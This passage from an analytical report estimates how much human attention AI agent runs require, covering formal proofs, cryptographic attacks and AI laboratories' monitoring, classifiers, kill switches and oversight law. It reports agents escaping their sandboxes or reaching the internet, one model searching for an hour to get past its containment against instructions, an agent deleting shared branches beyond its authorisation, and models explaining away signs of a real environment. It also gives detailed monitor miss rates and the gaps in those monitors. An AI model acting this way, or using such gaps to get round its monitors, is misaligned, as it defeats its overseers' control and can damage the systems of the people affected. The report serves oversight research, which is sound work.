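| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 | 93 hours |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | more than 10,000 | at least 167 hours |

These checking times don't depend on the length of the proof. If agents took ten times as long to prove the same theorem, a person would still have the same statement to check. This is the clearest case of checking time that doesn't grow with the length of the run.

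The protocol figure comes from Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, one of the few reports that include how long people spent. The company's staff spent one to two times as long on the formal proof as on writing the paper, whereas a typical formalisation takes about ten times as long. The staff spent most of their time on statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of versions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, warns that people still need to check that its statements match the papers.

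A checker also doesn't help anyone understand the proof. The agents wrote their Fermat proof without comments, and Anthropic quotes Claude's assessment that it is "not readable as mathematics". Anyone who wants to learn from it or build on its ideas still has a lot of reading to do.

### Attacks on encryption

Cryptography is harder to check automatically. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic says one researcher worked on the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview over the course of a week. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model's work took about 60 hours.

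If the researcher spent a full 40-hour week on it, each hour of the model's work took 40 minutes of human attention. If the researcher spent one hour a day, it took seven minutes. Both figures are far above the Fermat run's maximum of 48 seconds, partly because dozens of agents in that run shared one researcher's attention.

A program can test an attack on a weakened version of a scheme. But the claim about the full scheme is an estimate of how much computing an attacker would need, and people have to check the reasoning behind it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July.

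The time needed for such checking is clearer for a second result in the same announcement, an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the method after about three days and refined it over the following days, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two researchers then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month before they were confident it was correct. If the run lasted a week and the checking took 300 hours, people spent almost two hours checking for every hour the model worked.

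Steering took much less time, but there might have been no result without it. At first, the model kept responding that improving on earlier attacks was impossible. Willison (2026) quotes some of the researcher's replies, including "we want to find new attacks". Anthropic calls the AES discovery fully autonomous, which is fair only if such encouragement doesn't count as human help.

| Project | Run | People's part during the run | How the result was checked |
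|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | 11 days, dozens of agents | One researcher's occasional instructions | Lean and two outside tools |
| Fermat, repeat | 28.7 hours, 1,000 agents | No steering | Lean |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days, dozens of agents | Direction by some or all of 31 contributors | Lean |
| HAWK | About 60 hours of work by the model | One researcher over a week | Shared with HAWK's designers before publication |
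| AES | Several days | Short prompts | Several hundred hours of human work |

The time people spend steering a run is a poor guide to the total attention a project needs. The Fermat and AES runs both needed only brief human input while they were under way. Computers then checked the Fermat proof, but two people were busy for almost a month after the much shorter AES run.

### Test runs that reached real systems

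Someone was waiting for the result in all these projects, but nobody was waiting for the most important results of the security tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

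Anthropic discovered all four incidents by searching saved transcripts, so any live monitoring had failed to stop them or bring them to the company's attention. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

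Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Reviewing the flagged transcripts by hand, at one minute each, would have taken one person 153,000 hours, or about 77 years of full-time work.

As in content moderation, a random audit would probably have missed incidents this rare. The first three involved six of 141,006 runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), so a random sample of 10,000 runs would have had a 64% chance of containing none of the six. Searching for signs of internet access is much more efficient, but only if someone has thought of that danger and collected all the relevant transcripts.

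The agents were also unlikely to ask for help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning by the models. Learning theory relies on an agent recognising unfamiliar situations, but an agent that explains away evidence that its surroundings are real has no reason to ask for help.

Checking beforehand that the test environment was offline would probably have prevented all four incidents, since the same outside partner had built all the tests. That check takes the same time whether the tests last an hour or a week. It wouldn't have helped in a separate case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. They needed to watch how the model used it.

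### Which runs become public

The August run shows that agents can work for 11 days with little steering and produce a correct result, at least when a computer can check it. We can't infer from it how much attention such projects usually take, because companies mostly publish the ones that worked.

The reports include some failures. Anthropic's agents made several unsuccessful attempts at Fermat's theorem before August. When Martin and colleagues put about 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. If each attempt at a project takes 20 hours of preparation and one in five succeeds, a report on only the successful attempt would show 20 hours, but each success would take 100 hours on average.

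Comparing projects doesn't solve this, since the Fermat and HAWK runs differed in task, model and number of agents as well as length. Following one person doing the same work with longer runs would be more informative, and *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) comes fairly close. In late 2025, Corwin spent an hour a night with Claude trying to finish a single feature of a computer game. A year later, agents on several computers worked on the game day and night and completed about eight changes a day, while Corwin spent an hour a night testing the game by playing it.

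The nightly hour stayed the same while the agents' hours multiplied, which looks like strongly sublinear growth in attention. But Corwin also spends a lot of time talking to an AI assistant, often on walks, so total attention may well have risen. The hour also reflects how much time a hobby allows, which isn't necessarily how much the game needs. If eight changes share the hour, each gets seven and a half minutes. At an hour a night, a fault that appears once in fifty hours of play would usually go unnoticed for weeks.

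Reports of failures have the opposite problem, because they leave out the runs in which nobody noticed anything wrong. Anthropic could report its incidents because it had kept the transcripts and searched them. A company that did neither would have nothing to report, even if its agents had done worse. The known delays in detecting incidents are also likely to be too short on average, because an incident that stays hidden for three years can't be reported until those years have passed.

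## Monitoring practice at AI laboratories and legal rules on human oversight

Searching old transcripts, as Anthropic did after its test incidents, finds harm only after it has happened. Laboratories use permission prompts and AI monitors to stop an agent before or during a harmful action, and they keep staff on call to respond to alerts.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

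The 93% figure doesn't prove that users are tired. If most of the proposed actions are fine, someone who reads every action could accept as many as someone who reads none. To tell these two users apart, we'd need to know how many of the accepted actions each would have refused after reading them properly.

The figure does show that prompts rarely change what the agent does. If each prompt takes five seconds to answer, 1,000 prompts take 83 minutes, and the agent proceeds as planned after 930 of them. That is about 71 seconds of attention for each of the 70 refusals, which is worthwhile if the refusal saves a database, but not if the user only wanted a different file name.

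Before 2026, users who were tired of approving prompts had two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and it interferes with tasks that need internet access. Or they could turn off all the prompts and have no protection.

### What auto mode leaves to a person

In 2026, Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code. It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action before it happens.

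| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Nobody; always allowed |
| Editing files inside the project | Nobody; always allowed |
| Commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere, starting subagents | The classifier |
| Continuing after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session | The user |

Edits inside the project need no approval because the user can review and undo them later. Users can also add rules that always allow certain actions, but auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any command.

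The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flagged.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data, and 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one such incident, an agent that was asked to clean up old branches of a project deleted them from the shared server.

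| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the miss rate. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a person spends three minutes on every block, using the first stage alone would take about 390 extra hours of human time for each additional harmful action it stopped. Few companies would spend that much time to protect a test server, though a bank might to protect its payment system.

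The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic says auto mode is much better for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who read each one carefully. If a careful reading catches 95% of dangerous actions, a user who reads only some prompts and approves the rest unread would have to read at least 87% of them to catch as many as auto mode's classifier does. Few people probably still read that many by the thousandth prompt, so auto mode may well be safer than manual approval on long runs, even though it is worse on short ones.

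A 17% miss rate is still too high for work where one mistake is a disaster. In the harm-budget example from the cost models, a run could last 1,000 steps within the budget if the reviewer caught 90% of harmful steps, but only about 590 if the reviewer caught 83%. Anthropic warns against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Detecting dangerous commands better won't fix this, because only the user knows what he or she meant. Clearer instructions might fix it, and writing them would shift some attention from approving actions to steering the AI.

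### Escalation during long sessions

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and takes no human time. The user learns of the blocks only after three in a row or 20 in total.

The limit of 20 doesn't depend on how long the session lasts. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent that takes only harmless actions will reach the limit after the classifier has judged about 5,000 of them. If the count restarted each time a person stepped in, a run with 50,000 such actions would need ten interventions, and one with 500,000 would need a hundred. Escalations would grow in proportion to the length of the run, but they would occur far less often than manual prompts. Approving 5,000 actions by hand at five seconds each would take almost seven hours.

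When Claude Code runs without a user interface, there is nobody to ask about blocked actions, so auto mode ends the run. An agent left alone for a week could be stopped only because it had been working for a long time. A limit on blocks per 1,000 actions would avoid this, but an agent that repeatedly attempted harmful actions could then continue for longer before anyone found out.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

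Auto mode checks actions before they happen. OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents, as first described earlier in 2026, reviewed actions afterwards. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' actions and reasoning, and the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. The monitoring covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

In five months, OpenAI's monitoring system processed tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, and many of those came from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team read the flagged conversations. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden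 plan.

The monitor raised about seven alerts a day. If each took half an hour to review, one person could handle a day's alerts in three and a half hours. If "tens of millions" of trajectories means 20 million, people saw one in 20,000. This is the lowest rate of human review among workplaces with published figures, but it leaves out the time people spent building the monitor, running the tests and following up on what they found.

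The number of alerts doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported separately. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, and they are least likely to notice the subtle failures that a monitor is supposed to catch.

High coverage can also be misleading, because a laboratory can monitor 99.9% of its coding traffic and still have a gap somewhere else. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored all training and other model use involving tools. In July, research models had broken out of their isolation during a security test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

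OpenAI then extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. For the stronger Astra models, it monitored every use that involved tools. Monitoring now takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The computing power needed grows in proportion to the agents' activity, but people do almost none of the monitoring.

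### Four automatic layers before a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists what stands between an agent's action and a human reader by October:

1. Probes inspect the model's internal activity.
2. A second model reviews what the probes flag.
3. An investigating agent examines the cases that remain.
4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. People respond.

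Suppose each of the four automatic layers passes on 5% of what it receives. Out of a million actions, 50,000 would reach the second layer, 2,500 the third and 125 the fourth, and about six would reach a person. If each layer passed on 10%, 100 would reach a person. Small software changes can therefore change the human workload far more than hiring one more reviewer would.

Misses accumulate across monitoring layers. If each of four layers passes on 95% of the harmful cases it receives, only 81% reach a person. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the second stage clears some dangerous actions that the first flagged. OpenAI looks for misses by testing its layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and by auditing current traffic.

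Long runs are harder to monitor because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something unacceptable. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to the company's Slack channel, while the rules of the coding contest it was working on called for a public post on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI responded by looking at whole trajectories as well as single actions.

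If a monitor rereads the whole record after each action, it reads about 500,000 actions, counting repeats, over a run of 1,000 actions, and about 50 million over a run of 10,000. Software does that reading, but a person may also need longer to understand an alert that comes late in a long run.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework propose a similar starting point, an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. The framework is a policy for future risks and gives no figures for alerts or reviewers. More generally, it is unclear how well such monitoring works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

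### From an alert to a stopped run

Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitor pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

This rule limits how long an agent can continue while people think. The staff may still need ten hours to understand what happened, but the agent is idle meanwhile, so slow reading wastes computing time instead of adding to the danger. The same principle lets an Aurora truck wait by the roadside for its remote staff.

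An incident on 20 September showed that people can be watching an agent without being able to stop it quickly. A research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration fault and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after 2.5 hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under the August rule, OpenAI should have paused the work about two hours sooner if the alert had the highest priority. More human monitors would have made little difference, because someone was already looking at the incident within 18 minutes.

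OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and later introduced a central way to stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system connected to every research job that runs a model. It stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the researcher forgot to build a stop into their own program. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

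An agent that takes an action every five seconds can take seven more in 35 seconds, compared with 1,800 in 2.5 hours. Seven more actions seems safe enough for one agent, but OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. At the same pace, they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds, so even a fast halt doesn't replace containment.

The 35 seconds also start only once someone decides to stop the job. In the September incident, even an immediate decision would have come 18 minutes after the agent's first contact with the outside. OpenAI no longer waits for someone to decide in this kind of breach. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically, before people investigate.

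### Where OpenAI relies on people

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The safeguards change from stage to stage, as 日本時事新聞 explains.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, Slack, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
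| Public release | Customers' data and tools | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

(Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.)

During research, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through the containment. An annual test by human experts would take much less computing power, but could miss a fault that appeared a week later. When models do the testing, the amount of human attention needed depends mainly on how many faults they find, so a well-built environment could run for months with little supervision.

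A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The time people spend reviewing each model or training run doesn't depend on how many hours the agents later work. If a review takes 500 person-hours and the model then works for a million agent-hours, the review adds less than two seconds of human attention per agent-hour. Each new model needs its own review, however, so total review time depends on how often the company moves a model to the next stage.

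Employees who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally must also use Auto-Review, which judges potentially risky actions and returns them to the user. The user thus remains the first human reviewer for many problems, and the safety teams handle the rare serious ones. This saves the safety teams time, but users who want the task finished may be tempted to approve an action too readily.

### The arithmetic of flags

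Whether people can keep up with a monitor depends on how many actions it flags and how long each flag takes to review. Suppose a laboratory's agents take one million actions a day, a monitor flags 0.4% of them, and a person needs three minutes to review each flag. Reviewing the 4,000 flags takes 200 hours, which is a day's work for 25 full-time reviewers. If the agents also run at weekends, the laboratory needs 35 reviewers to cover all seven days.

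The 0.4% matches the share of ordinary actions that Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks. Those blocks go back to the agent instead of to a person, so they don't take up human reviewers' time.

If ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor catches all ten, only one flag in 400 marks a harmful action. A reviewer who reads 160 flags a day will see a harmful action about every two and a half days, and people are known to miss rare targets. If the monitor catches 83% of the harmful actions and the 25 reviewers recognise 70% of those, they stop about six of the ten.

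If activity doubles and the laboratory hires no more reviewers, the monitor has to flag half as large a share of actions. Agent-hours per researcher at OpenAI, for example, nearly doubled between mid-August and October. The table assumes the same 25 reviewers and the same ten harmful actions per million.

| Actions per day | Share the monitor can flag | Harmful actions per day | Flags that are real, at best |
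|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.4% | 10 | 1 in 400 |
| 10 million | 0.04% | 100 | 1 in 40 |
| 100 million | 0.004% | 1,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 400 million | 0.001% | 4,000 | All |
| 1 billion | 0.0004% | 10,000 | All |

A team of fixed size could in principle see every harmful action at volumes up to 400 million actions a day, provided the monitor became 400 times more selective without missing more harmful actions. Above that volume, even a perfect monitor would flag more harmful actions than the team could read. At a billion actions a day, 6,000 harmful ones would go unread.

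A fixed team can't keep up indefinitely unless the agents become safer. Grouping alerts helps if many have the same cause, as when Waymo marks a whole district as having no power. An automatic response also helps, since people then need to read only enough cases to know whether it is working.

Three minutes may not be enough to review an alert from a long run. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a week of an agent's work, the original 4,000 flags would take 1,333 hours and require 167 reviewers. The flag rate would have to fall to 0.06% for 25 reviewers to be enough again.

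Stopping an agent before a person has looked can be worthwhile even when most flags are false alarms. Suppose a needless pause costs $1,000 and letting a real breach continue costs $1 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the flag is real exceeds about one in 1,000, so a one in 400 chance is enough. Where a pause costs almost as much as a breach, as on a server that customers depend on, someone has to look first.

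### Whether AI reviewers can replace human judgment

The automatic layers work best on concrete violations, such as unauthorised deletions. Supervisors of long research assignments also have to judge whether a plan is good, and AI reviewers do much worse at this.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

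The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models scored within the range expected from guessing.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging research plans, although both were among the strongest models on general agent tests. Success on such tests therefore seems to be poor evidence that a model can judge research plans.

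With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, the model got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one fits the question. Developers might be able to correct this bias.

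In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither the people nor the model had enough time. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. This is a fair reason not to treat the model's 60% as the limit of what models can do, and the people's 77% may also understate what careful human reviewers can do.

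The 77% figure also makes human judgment look more reliable than it was. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion and filtering, and rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly held preferences were counted. Four researchers scored each proposal, so at ten minutes each, one proposal took about 40 minutes of human time. A quick look by one tired expert won't give a laboratory dependable judgment on an agent's research plans, and having four experts review each plan is expensive.

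TASTE suggests keeping people for the decisions that need judgment, which is roughly what laboratories do. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. These decisions are much rarer than an agent's actions, but each takes longer. If agents produce ten times as many research plans, people have to choose among ten times as many or let the agents choose badly. TASTE doesn't test whether a model can recognise a dangerous command, so it is no reason to distrust Anthropic's classifier or OpenAI's monitors.

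### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Laboratories designed all these arrangements themselves. The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or marks exams. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output, and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

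Run length isn't on the list, though it could count as part of the context. A regulator might reasonably expect closer oversight of a system that makes hiring decisions unattended for a month than of one that stops after each applicant, but the Article gives no formula for how much closer. It requires "commensurate" oversight, which means more for a riskier system, and doesn't specify whether twice the risk calls for twice the time.

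The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. An amendment proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 moves it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Most coding agents aren't high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to them even then. Fortune (2026) reports that developers of the most capable general-purpose models have other duties, including adopting a safety policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first wrote that policy as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company follows EU and Californian law, applies mainly to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases involving attempts to get around oversight. A week-long run inside a laboratory may therefore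 be subject mostly to the laboratory's own rules.

### Whether any rule sets an amount of attention

None of these rules specifies how many minutes a person must spend on oversight. Article 14 comes closest, for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If two people each spent one minute per match, 1,000 matches would take about 33 hours of their combined time. The attention required grows in proportion to the number of matches, but the rule sets a minimum number of people and not a minimum time, so two quick glances could be presented as two confirmations.

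The EU's content moderation law and the later text of California's robotaxi bill also leave open how much human oversight is required. US lawmakers are also pushing for AI "kill switches", Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Such a law would require a means of stopping an agent, but would not require anyone to be watching when it needs to be stopped. The UK's AISI is developing technical best practice with the companies and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

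There are good reasons not to set a fixed review time in law. Ten minutes per decision would be far too long for a harmless file edit, while the attack on AES took two researchers several hundred hours to check. A review time that suits today's agents would also probably be wrong within a year.

Human approval can be a formality if nobody measures whether the oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Human sign-off also makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

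The American insurer Cigna provides an extreme example. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used a computer system to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figures are right, a doctor signed every refusal, but the reviews took only about 100 hours in total.

A legal minimum of one minute per decision would rule out 1.2-second reviews, but a reviewer could comply by leaving the page open without reading it. Testing what reviewers catch would be better. If a company plants 29 errors among an agent's ordinary actions and its reviewers find them all, the regulator can be about 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. At three minutes each, reading the planted errors takes less than an hour and a half. The company would have to repeat the test, because reviewers may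 be less alert in the twentieth week than in the first.
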